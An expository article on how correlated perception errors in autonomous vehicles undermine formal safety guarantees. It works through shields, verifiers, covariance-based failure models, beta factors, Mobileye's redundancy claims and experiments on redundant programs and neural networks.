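# Correlated perception failures and formal safety guarantees for learned systems

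## What does a safety guarantee promise when a system sees through a learned component?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a machine, as a model describes it, stays out of a given set of unsafe states, either always or with at least a stated probability. Mature proof methods exist for classical control systems, where engineers can usually treat the controller's inputs as the true state. Guarantees are harder to prove for automated cars, aircraft and robots, because a neural network has to interpret data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) before any safety rule can apply. The proof is about real obstacles and distances, but the controller acts on the network's output, which is sometimes wrong.

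Safety depends on whether perception errors share a cause, as well as on how often they occur. Many safety arguments can tolerate an occasional error because the next camera frame or another sensor corrects it. They can tolerate far fewer errors that share a cause. For example, fog can hide the same obstacle from several sensors, frame after frame, in every car on a road.

### From camera to brake

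A car is approaching an obstacle in its lane. The *state* is the set of facts that the safety analysis needs, here the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. A camera produces an *observation*, an array of pixel values that depend on the state but also on conditions such as low sun, rain or dirt on the lens. The *perception component*, which is the learned part, estimates the state from the observation. The software then uses this estimate to compute *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements such as "obstacle within braking distance". Meanwhile, a driving policy proposes an action, such as holding the present speed. A *shield*, a filter that runs while the car drives, checks the proposed action against the predicates and either passes it on or substitutes braking. The car moves, the state changes, and the loop repeats.

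Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a loop, without the shield, as four equations:

- sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here s is the true state, e the condition of the environment at that moment, o the observation, ŝ the estimate and u the action. Peper and colleagues assume that the engineers know π and f, and they treat g and h as black boxes. Sensing and dynamics depend on s, but the controller receives only ŝ. A *perception error* is a difference between s and ŝ, and it matters to a safety rule only if it changes whether one of the rule's predicates is true.

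*Safer Than Perception*, by Fränzle and Hein, distinguishes failing to detect an object, misclassifying it, and getting its speed or position wrong. It also shows that a rule's logical form affects how much error the rule tolerates. In its example, a car considers pulling out around an obstacle into the oncoming lane. The condition "there is an obstacle ahead" is a long chain of *or*s over small cells of road, so detecting any part of the obstacle makes it true. The condition "the oncoming lane is safe" requires that no cell contain a pedestrian, a car or a motorcycle, so missing a single motorcycle can be enough for the software to treat the condition as true when it is false. "The lane ahead is clear" is fragile for the same reason. Fränzle and Hein report that object detection rates in poor visibility are often below two thirds, far too low for any safety target, and they go on to rewrite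 the rules to tolerate more error.

### What the verifier proves and what the shield enforces

A *verifier* is a method or tool used before deployment to try to prove that a model of the car and its surroundings satisfies a safety property. When the model involves chance, it is usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

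Safety then has an exact definition. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, mark some states as unsafe and call the system safe over n steps, with probability bound p, if

max over all policies π of Pr(the system reaches an unsafe state within n steps) ≤ p.

The maximum makes the bound hold for the worst policy the system might follow. The bound covers only n steps because, as the review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen if the system runs forever, so almost nothing would count as safe without the limit. Engineers therefore choose n to match the length of a mission, a battery charge or, in the car's case, the approach to the obstacle.

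Some verifiers cover the worst case instead of using probabilities. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car almost identical to the one described above. It has a front camera, a network that estimates distance from the image, and a learned controller that sets the brake twenty times a second. Because no formula describes what a camera will record, they replaced the camera with a *surrogate*, another neural network that generates images for any given distance and speed. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In the greyscale version, they proved for 6,536 cells that the car stops in time from every start in the cell and for every image the surrogate can generate. In each of the other 3,464, they found at least one run that fails.

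Because this proof covers every image in the set at every step, it holds even when errors are dependent, whether one bad condition lasts for the whole approach or a new one arises with each frame. The guarantee can fail if the camera produces an image outside the set, and Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee linking the surrogate to the camera it replaces.

Engineers compute a shield in advance, but it acts while the car drives. They start from the unsafe states and work backwards, adding every state from which the environment could force a crash whatever the car does. The shield blocks any action that could lead into this enlarged set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. In the obstacle example, the computation gives the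 shortest distance at which braking still works for each speed, and the shield applies the brake before the car gets any closer.

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea of a shield to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and may try something disastrous on the way. The idea came from earlier work by Bloem and others on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield receives a label computed from the true state. In their worked example, a hot-water tank, the label gives the range in which the water level lies, and the gauge is never wrong. They prove that the system can violate the safety rule only after the environment has behaved in a way that the model excludes.

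Assuming that a shield knows the system's true state is reasonable for a water tank, but for a camera it ignores the hardest part of the problem. According to Scarbro and colleagues, existing shields either assumed perfect perception, meaning that every observation a state can produce maps back to exactly that state, or required a mathematical model of how observations arise and how the network interprets them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

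Even with perfect inputs, common probabilistic shields can fail because they judge each action separately and allow it if the added risk is small. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show with small examples that a policy can take one permitted risk after another until the total exceeds the limit. They propose shields that do bound the total, but again only for the model used to build them.

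### The condition in front of the guarantee

The verifier and the shield thus give guarantees of the same form. The strict guarantee is that if the predicates are correct at every step, the car does not hit the obstacle. The probabilistic guarantee is that if the predicates are wrong at no more than a given rate, and in a given pattern, the car hits the obstacle within n steps with probability at most p. The assumption about the pattern of errors is easy to leave out, and most of the trouble with shared causes comes from omitting it.

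A conditional guarantee can be useful. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows that the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. But someone has to establish that error bound. The roboticist Luca Carlone told the magazine that the control module acts on perception results and "there's no guarantee that those results are correct".

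Verifying the network too would require a specification, a complete written statement of which output is right for which input. For a sorting program, the specification is that the output contains the same items in ascending order. For a pedestrian detector, it would have to state which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. The definition might start with a head above a torso, but "head" and "torso" would then need definitions in terms of pixels, and so would the terms used to define them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) follows this regress and concludes that no complete definition exists. More effort would not produce one. As Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021), engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody has a succinct statement of what the right output is.

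*Generate and Verify* (2020) calls a formal specification of correct pedestrian classification impossible, and partly works around this by training a network that produces an image from a short description of a scene. A verifier can then check whether the perception component recovers the description from the image. The surrogate camera in the braking study works similarly and has the same limitation, since the proof covers only generated images.

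Engineers can write a requirement about the world instead of about pixels. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety case for BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, gives the example that the car shall detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Anyone can understand that requirement, and testers can measure it. The paper adds that no current perception system meets it with probability 1, and that enough testing will always turn up violations. The car needs the network because it has no independent, reliable way of knowing whether an obstacle is there. It therefore cannot check the requirement on the road, since the ground truth is not available at run time, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes.

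This leaves a measured error rate. Estimating the risk of a whole approach requires combining the error rates of each sensor in each frame, and the way to combine them depends on how the errors are related.

### How errors can depend on each other

Two errors A and B are *independent* if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

so that learning of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are *conditionally independent* given some condition C, such as the weather, if the same product rule holds once C is fixed:

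P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

A *common cause* is a condition or defect that raises the error rate of several sensors, frames or vehicles at once. Suppose a camera and a lidar err independently of each other on both clear and foggy days, but both err more often in fog. Over the whole year, their errors are dependent, because a camera miss is evidence of fog, and fog makes a lidar miss more likely. The next section shows how much this changes the probability of failure.

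The definition of the state can contain an unstated assumption of this kind. In the MDP that Scarbro and colleagues use for imperfect perception, the probability of each new observation depends only on the new true state. Unless that state includes the fog, the model treats observations in successive frames as conditionally independent given the positions of the car and obstacle, as if the weather were sampled again at every step.

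Dependence *across sensors* is the best-known case, since engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding redundancy. A redundant system has several *channels*, each a complete path from sensor to predicate, and it gains little if they fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems, whose design they shared. Using different kinds of sensor helps, but bad weather can still affect several kinds at once. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the safety model of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but still relies on an approximate form of independence between sensors. Werling and colleagues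 also assume independence in a first, simplified analysis of three sensors that vote, reasoning that camera, lidar and radar work differently.

The car in the example has many chances to detect the obstacle across successive frames, but these are not independent trials, because the obstacle's shape, the lighting and the network stay the same from one moment to the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expects that a system which overestimates the distance in one frame will tend to overestimate it in the next, and recommends assuming this positive dependence unless there are strong arguments against it. That seems the right default, since a persistent overestimate delays braking for longer than a brief one. Some models allow for persistence, such as the one in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*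 (2025), which represents missed detections by a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The paper assumes the switching rates are known in advance, and lists this as a limitation because they may vary with weather, traffic and light.

Dependence *across predicates* arises when several statements come from the same data. Fränzle and Hein mention a network that labels a pedestrian as a waste bin. This one mistake makes "there is a pedestrian here" wrongly false and "there is a waste bin here" wrongly true at the same time, so a rule that uses both statements cannot treat one as an independent check on the other. Measured quantities can also be linked. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that the value of one property of an object can affect the error in another.

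Finally, errors can be dependent *across vehicles*. Cars that run the same software share the same network and the same gaps in what it learned, so if one car misperceives a scene, the next is likely to as well. Jackson and colleagues mention Tesla owners who posted demonstrations of their cars repeating mistakes that had led to fatal accidents. A bound p on the risk of a single approach does not capture this dependence, because its model includes only one car.

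## How much do shared causes change the probability of failure?

Suppose a car has two detectors and will brake if either reports an obstacle. Each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the car fails to brake only when both miss the same one. If the misses are independent, that happens once in a million obstacles. If the two detectors always miss the same obstacles, it happens once in 1,000, and the second detector adds nothing. A shared cause usually puts the true figure between these two.

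### The covariance formula and the Fréchet bounds

Let A be the event that the first detector misses an obstacle, B the event that the second one does, and p_A and p_B their probabilities. The *covariance* of the two events is the amount by which they depart from the product rule for independence:

Cov(A, B) = P(A and B) − p_A p_B.

Rearranging gives the joint failure probability:

P(A and B) = p_A p_B + Cov(A, B).

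This holds for any two events. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use it for pairs of programs and point out that the same mathematics describes any two channels, whether hardware or software. Engineers often quote the *correlation* ρ instead, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

Cov(A, B) = ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

If nobody knows the covariance, the two miss rates still limit the answer. The *Fréchet bounds*, which hold under any dependence, are

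max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p_A, p_B).

The upper bound holds because the detectors cannot both miss an obstacle more often than either one misses. The lower bound holds because P(A or B) = p_A + p_B − P(A and B), which cannot exceed 1. For the two detectors, the bounds are 0 and 1,000 joint misses per million obstacles. Independence gives 1 per million, so dependence can lower the rate by at most 1 per million but can raise it by as much as 999.

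### Two detectors in fog

Now suppose that the car meets 1% of its obstacles in fog, where each detector misses 5% of them. In clear weather, each misses 0.0505%. The overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000:

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.000505 = 0.001.

Suppose also that the detectors err independently given the weather. The product rule then applies separately in fog and in clear weather, and the joint miss rate is the weighted average:

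0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.000505² ≈ 0.000025.

About 25 in every million obstacles are missed by both detectors, 25 times as many as if the detectors failed independently. Fog accounts for 99% of these joint misses, and in fog both detectors miss 1 obstacle in 400. If the first detector misses an obstacle, the probability that there is fog is 50% rather than 1%, and the probability that the second detector also misses the obstacle is 2.5% rather than 0.1%.

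Adding a third detector of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 1.25 per million, but the rate would be 1 per billion if the detectors failed independently. Three detectors therefore perform slightly worse than two independent ones would, which would jointly miss 1 per million.

Better performance in clear weather barely lowers the joint miss rate either. If engineers eliminated every clear-weather miss, each detector's miss rate would halve, but the joint rate would fall only from 25.3 to 25.0 per million. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found a similar pattern in language models that infer what their teammates in cooperative tasks want or believe. The error rate fell from 32% for the weakest model they compared to 11% for the strongest, but the chance that three observers all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the observers' errors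 had been independent, that chance would have been 0.15% for the strongest model.

The figure of 25 per million also relies on fog being uniform. Suppose that half of the fog is light, with a miss rate of 1%, and half is dense, with a miss rate of 9%. The average in fog is still 5%, but the joint miss rate rises to 41 per million. Littlewood and colleagues give the general formula:

P(A and B) = p_A p_B + cov₁ + cov₂,

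where cov₁ is the covariance between the two channels' failure rates across conditions, and cov₂ is the average covariance that remains within each condition. Assuming independence given the weather sets cov₂ to zero. Littlewood and colleagues expect it to be positive in most cases, because a narrow class of inputs tends to pose similar problems to both designs. They therefore recommend that a regulator treat the figure calculated this way as a limit on what a manufacturer may claim. The true joint failure rate is probably higher.

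### Why separately built channels fail together

Having separate teams build the two detectors does not rule out shared failures, even if the teams never influence each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, which studied flight-control and other critical software for which several teams write programs to the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote.

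Their model has two random steps. The first draws a program from the population of all programs that teams might write, and the second draws an input from those that occur in use. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input x, which Littlewood and colleagues call the *difficulty* of x. Two programs drawn separately fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

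P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)),

where E is the average and Var the variance over inputs. The first term is the independent prediction. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur). Anyone who simply multiplies the average failure rates is tacitly assuming that no input is harder than any other.

The fog example is the same model with two levels of difficulty, and the variance of the miss rate accounts for the extra 24 joint misses per million. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five inputs and four possible programs. No program fails on the easiest input, which makes up 99% of use, while a randomly drawn program fails 70% of the time on the hardest. Overall, a single program fails 0.58% of the time, and two separately drawn programs fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures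 were independent, the joint rate would be 0.0034%, about 110 times lower.

When programs share causes of failure, a majority vote can need many more of them to reach a very low failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, in which no program failed on about 99% of inputs and at most 10% of programs failed on any one input. A majority vote needed seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. They also found that adding programs does not always help, because on any input where more than half of the population fails, a larger vote makes a wrong majority more likely. As the number of programs grows, the system's failure rate therefore approaches the frequency of such inputs (plus half the frequency of inputs on which exactly half of the population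 fails) instead of zero. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added.

In perception, the "programs" are networks that different teams might train, and the "inputs" are scenes. Separate teams and separate training data can at best make errors independent given the scene. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night is still hard for all of the networks to detect. However, the model describes the average over all pairs of networks. The two networks in a particular pair might fail on entirely different scenes, and only measurements of that pair can show whether they do. The next section covers such measurements.

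### When different methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

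If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

Suppose the second detector is a radar that works as well in fog as in clear weather, but misses 5% of obstacles in tunnels, where metal surfaces interfere with it. Tunnels also account for 1% of obstacles and never contain fog, and the first detector works normally in them. Each detector still misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, but both miss only 0.76 per million. Even without assuming independence, the separate rates for fog, tunnels and other roads cap the joint rate at 505 per million instead of 1,000, because one of the two detectors works well in fog and the other works well in tunnels.

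Negative correlation can lower the probability of joint failure only slightly below what independence would give, as the Fréchet bounds require, and this gain is hard to claim in advance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Using different methods helps mainly because it usually reduces positive covariance. If two methods are equally reliable and their difficulty functions differ, a pair of systems built with different methods should fail together less often than a pair built with the same method.

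That advantage can disappear if the second method is much worse. If the radar is replaced with a sensor that misses 5% of obstacles in all conditions, the new sensor's errors are independent of the first detector's, but both detectors miss the same 50 obstacles per million. That is twice as many as the original pair, which shared a weakness in fog. An independent second detector improves on the original pair only if its miss rate is below 2.5%, the rate at which the second of the original detectors misses an obstacle that the first has missed. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using different methods can make a system less reliable when it takes a majority vote among three channels.

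### The beta factor

Reliability engineers commonly summarise shared causes in a single number, the *beta factor*. According to Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, the nuclear industry introduced it in 1974, and it is now the most widely used model of its kind in nuclear, railway and process engineering. It assigns a fraction β of each channel's failures to common causes that disable every channel, and treats the rest as independent. For two channels with the same failure probability p,

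P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

When p is small, the first term usually dominates. In the fog example, a β of just 2.4% reproduces the 25 joint misses per million.

Engineers rarely have enough records of joint failures to measure β. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, instead provides a checklist of 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes, and converts the answers into a value for β. Govardhan Rao finds that this often overestimates β, and that the questions reflect the technology of the time they were written. A 2024 revision of part of the standard left the method unchanged, so it still covers no defences specific to artificial intelligence. The checklist also concentrates on design, whereas historical railway data pointed to operation as the main source of common-cause failures.

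A further weakness of using a single β for perception is that the right value depends on where the car drives. If fog covered 10% of driving instead of 1%, each detector's miss rate would rise about fivefold and the joint rate tenfold, to 250 per million. The matching β would rise from 2.4% to 4.1% even though the detectors and their software had not changed, so a value based only on the design cannot be right for both climates. The model can also be too pessimistic about larger systems. With β at 2.4%, it predicts that three detectors will all miss 24 obstacles per million, because it assumes that a common cause disables all of them. The correct figure in the example is 1.25, because fog only makes misses more likely.

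### Redundant and serial systems

All of these calculations concern a *redundant* system, which fails only when every part fails. A *serial* system fails when any part does. A car that brakes only if both detectors report an obstacle is serial with respect to missed obstacles, since one miss is enough to prevent braking. The probability that at least one detector misses is

P(A or B) = p_A + p_B − P(A and B),

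so the same covariance that raises the failure rate of the redundant system lowers that of the serial one by an equal amount. Positive dependence leaves the expected number of misses unchanged but concentrates them on fewer obstacles. Per million obstacles, the two detectors give:

| Relation between the errors | Both miss (redundant system fails) | At least one misses (serial system fails) |
|---|---|---|
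| Independent | 1 | 1,999 |
| Independent given the weather | 25 | 1,975 |
| Always the same obstacles | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The serial benefit is easier to see when errors are common. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are fully shared instead of independent, the failure rate rises from 4% to 20% for a redundant system and falls from 36% to 20% for a serial one. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a case with partial dependence. Two steps each fail 5% of the time, and their failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average Li measured between two stages of a system that detects and classifies network attacks. Compared with independence, this correlation lowers the probability that at least one step fails from 9.75% to 8.3% and raises the probability that both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%.

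A design is often redundant for one kind of error and serial for another. If a car brakes when either of its two detectors reports an obstacle, it fails to brake for an obstacle only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either makes it brake needlessly. A shared cause of misses therefore makes the car more dangerous, while a shared cause of false alarms reduces needless braking. These effects reverse if the car brakes only when both detectors report an obstacle.

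A serial system's failure probability never exceeds the sum of its parts' failure probabilities, whether or not the parts fail independently. This rule is known as the *union bound*. For the two detectors the sum is 2,000 per million, almost the same as the 1,999 for independent failures, so a safety argument for a serial system hardly needs evidence about dependence. For a redundant system, the bound without assuming independence is 1,000 per million, compared with 1 if the failures are independent, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on that evidence.

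### When a low correlation is misleading

In the fog example, the correlation between the two detectors' misses is only 0.024, which many people would dismiss as negligible. If two channels have the same failure probability p, the ratio of the true joint failure probability to the independent prediction is

P(both fail) / p² = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p.

With a failure rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.024 increases joint failures by about 10%. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same correlation multiplies joint failures by 25, and with a rate of 1 in a million, by about 24,000. A correlation is harmless to a redundant system only if it is small compared with the failure rate. For detectors that miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint miss rate.

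Correlation can understate the risk of joint failure even more when errors vary in size, as errors in measured distance do. Suppose that two sensors estimate the distance to an obstacle, and that fog is present 1% of the time. Each sensor's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in clear weather and 5 metres in fog, and are independent of the other's given the weather. The correlation is then zero, because fog makes large errors more likely in both sensors without making them err in the same direction. An overestimate of more than 5 metres is very rare in clear weather but occurs 16% of the time in fog. Both sensors overestimate by that much in about 252 cases per million, a hundred times the 2.5 that independence would predict. For a braking system, the joint probability of large errors matters far more than the correlation, which mostly reflects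 small errors in good weather.

With three or more channels, correlations between pairs do not determine the joint failure rate. Li gives two cases in which three parts each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. All three fail together 4% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. A majority vote among the three would fail 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A serial system, which fails if any part fails, would fail 96% of the time in the second case, compared with 87.5% under independence, even though every pair is positively correlated. To guarantee that dependence helps a serial system of three or more parts, Li needs a stronger condition called *association*, under which any two quantities that never decrease when another part fails have a covariance of at least zero. Eckhardt and Lee had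 already doubted in 1985 that one correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, so they described difficulty separately for each input.

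## Do separately built detectors fail independently, and could testing show it?

Developers want detectors to fail independently because that would make a car far easier to test. Suppose a car's perception may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million hours of driving without a dangerous failure. The test must be three times as long as the target interval because a system that only just missed the target would still have a 5% chance of passing. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to complete it.

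Two independent channels would reduce the testing needed. Weast (2020) sets out the calculation for Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Testers could then check each channel separately, which would take about 30,000 hours without a failure. Weast expects that a fleet of 100 cars could finish such a test in a few months.

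The saving shrinks if even a few failures have a shared cause. If 1% of each channel's failures also affect the other channel, both fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times the target rate. To meet the target, each channel could fail at most once in a million hours, and testing each one would take 3 million hours instead of 30,000.

Weast's calculation counts any two failures in the same hour as a joint failure, but many perception failures last only seconds. Two independent failures lasting one second each would overlap about once in 180 billion hours. Practically every joint failure would therefore come from a shared cause, so testers need to know how often shared causes occur.

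### Mobileye's argument for separate channels

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* aims for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. It proposes three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and it assumes that for any two of them

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs).

The assumption applies separately to misses and to "ghosts", which are detections of dangers that do not exist. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most 6cp², because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With c = 1, it is enough for each subsystem to make each kind of mistake at most once in about 77,000 hours. The paper therefore concludes that about 10⁵ test examples can replace 10⁹.

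The vote's reliability then depends on c, the factor by which dependence multiplies joint errors. In the previous section's fog example, c was 25. If subsystems that each err once in 77,000 hours shared 1% of their errors with each other, c would be nearly 800, and the vote could go wrong about once in 1.3 million hours instead of once in a billion.

The paper gives physical reasons for expecting a small c. Radar works well in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras work poorly in bad weather but are not misled by those objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that it makes a camera miss objects and makes a lidar report ghosts, because particles in the air reflect its pulses. These would be different kinds of mistake, so they would not count as a joint error. However, fog also weakens the lidar's pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults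 in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists shorter range and fewer returned points among fog's effects on lidar. A lidar with a shorter range misses distant obstacles, and so does a camera in the same fog.

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a later design with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own model of the surroundings, and the company ran two fleets of test cars to check that each channel could drive without the other. If mud covers a camera lens, the radar and lidar channel still works as designed, whereas Weast doubts that a system that combines all sensors in a single model could interpret the scene with one of them missing. Mobileye expects the split to reduce the driving data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

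Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison suits software crashes, which have internal causes, but fog is an external condition that can affect both channels at once, as a tunnel can cut off both phones' signals. Because the second channel pairs lidar with radar, it still has one sensor that works in fog, but it must then detect the obstacle with radar alone. Weast's doubt about combined systems applies here too.

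In an account of its safety methodology, Mobileye states that dividing the channels by sensor type makes them more independent, so the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' miss probabilities. But the product rule requires full independence, not just greater independence. Neither of the company's two accounts reports how many objects both channels missed. An article carried by MacSurfer makes a similar objection to the 2017 paper, citing Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the company assumed. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, acknowledges that comprehensive safety solutions for perception are still missing.

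BMW also uses separate sensor channels, but its engineers are more cautious about relying on redundancy. Its Personal Pilot L3 computes safety constraints from each channel separately and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates the constraints from at least two channels. Werling and colleagues still require each channel to keep its original level of integrity despite the redundancy. Their worked example also assumes that the car monitors for extreme weather and, when it finds it, hands control to the driver or performs an emergency manoeuvre. The voting channels therefore do not have to handle the worst shared conditions, provided the car recognises those conditions in time.

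### Twenty-seven programs written separately

The best-known experiment on independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), used ordinary software. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without working together. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

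The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different results at the limited precision the specification required. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the faults and concluded that small changes in how the teams worked, such as using different programming languages, would have done little to prevent shared failures.

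The result fits the difficulty models of the previous section, in which some inputs are hard for everyone. It does not show how large the effect is in perception, where the programs are neural networks and developers can vary things that Knight and Leveson's students could not, such as the training data and the sensor.

### Redundant neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested small image-recognition networks on simple tasks. In their main experiments, pairs of networks learned to recognise handwritten letters. The two networks had the same or separate training images, the same or different numbers of layers, and the same or different methods for setting their initial weights. In another experiment, five networks received images of the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for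 different sensors.

In the table, "design" covers both the number of layers and the initial weights. The last two columns follow from the measured correlations and error rates.

| Task and difference between the networks | Correlation of errors | Average error rate | Two networks both err | Both would err if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: same data, same design | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
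| Letters: same data, different design | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters: separate data, same design | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Letters: separate data, different design | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Digits: different viewing angles | 0.24 | 25% | 11% | 6% |

Changing the design made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation, but only because each network made more errors, so a lower correlation is not in itself a safety gain. The two networks still failed together on about 6.5% of letters. On a set of small colour photographs, separate data lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.65, but individual accuracy fell so much that joint errors rose from about 22% to 26%.

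Different viewing angles helped much more. Combining the five networks raised accuracy from an average of 75% for a single network to 89%, while combining five networks that had all seen the same letters raised it only from 91% to 92%. This supports Mobileye's view that different sensors are a better source of diversity than different software, although the networks' errors were still clearly correlated.

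Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train independence directly, by penalizing each network for giving the same wrong answer as the other. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation between two networks from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy from 93.5% to nearly 94.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average individual accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. With five networks, a strong enough penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also reduced accuracy. The penalty brought no further benefit for networks that already had different viewing angles.

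Differences in difficulty between images did not fully explain the correlated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them, and errors were still correlated within each group. The correlation was lowest in the most uncertain group, but even there it was 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on photographs for networks with separate data and designs. It was close to 1 for the images about which the networks were most confident. Wrong labels in the test set are one plausible explanation for this high correlation, because two networks that both read a mislabelled letter correctly will both count as wrong.

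These experiments show that developers cannot assume independence, but they do not measure the correlation in a real car. The images were tiny, and the networks erred thousands of times more often than a safe car could. A camera and a radar also differ from each other far more than two views of the same digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues share this reservation and leave open whether training for independence would help with real sensors and harder tasks. A count of the obstacles that both a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel missed on real roads would be better evidence.

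### What makes different sensors fail together

Possenti and colleagues classify sensor faults by origin instead of by sensor, which makes shared causes easier to see. Their five classes, which cover cameras, lidar and radar, are hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. Many hardware faults, such as a weakening laser or a dead pixel, affect only one sensor, but causes in the other classes often affect several.

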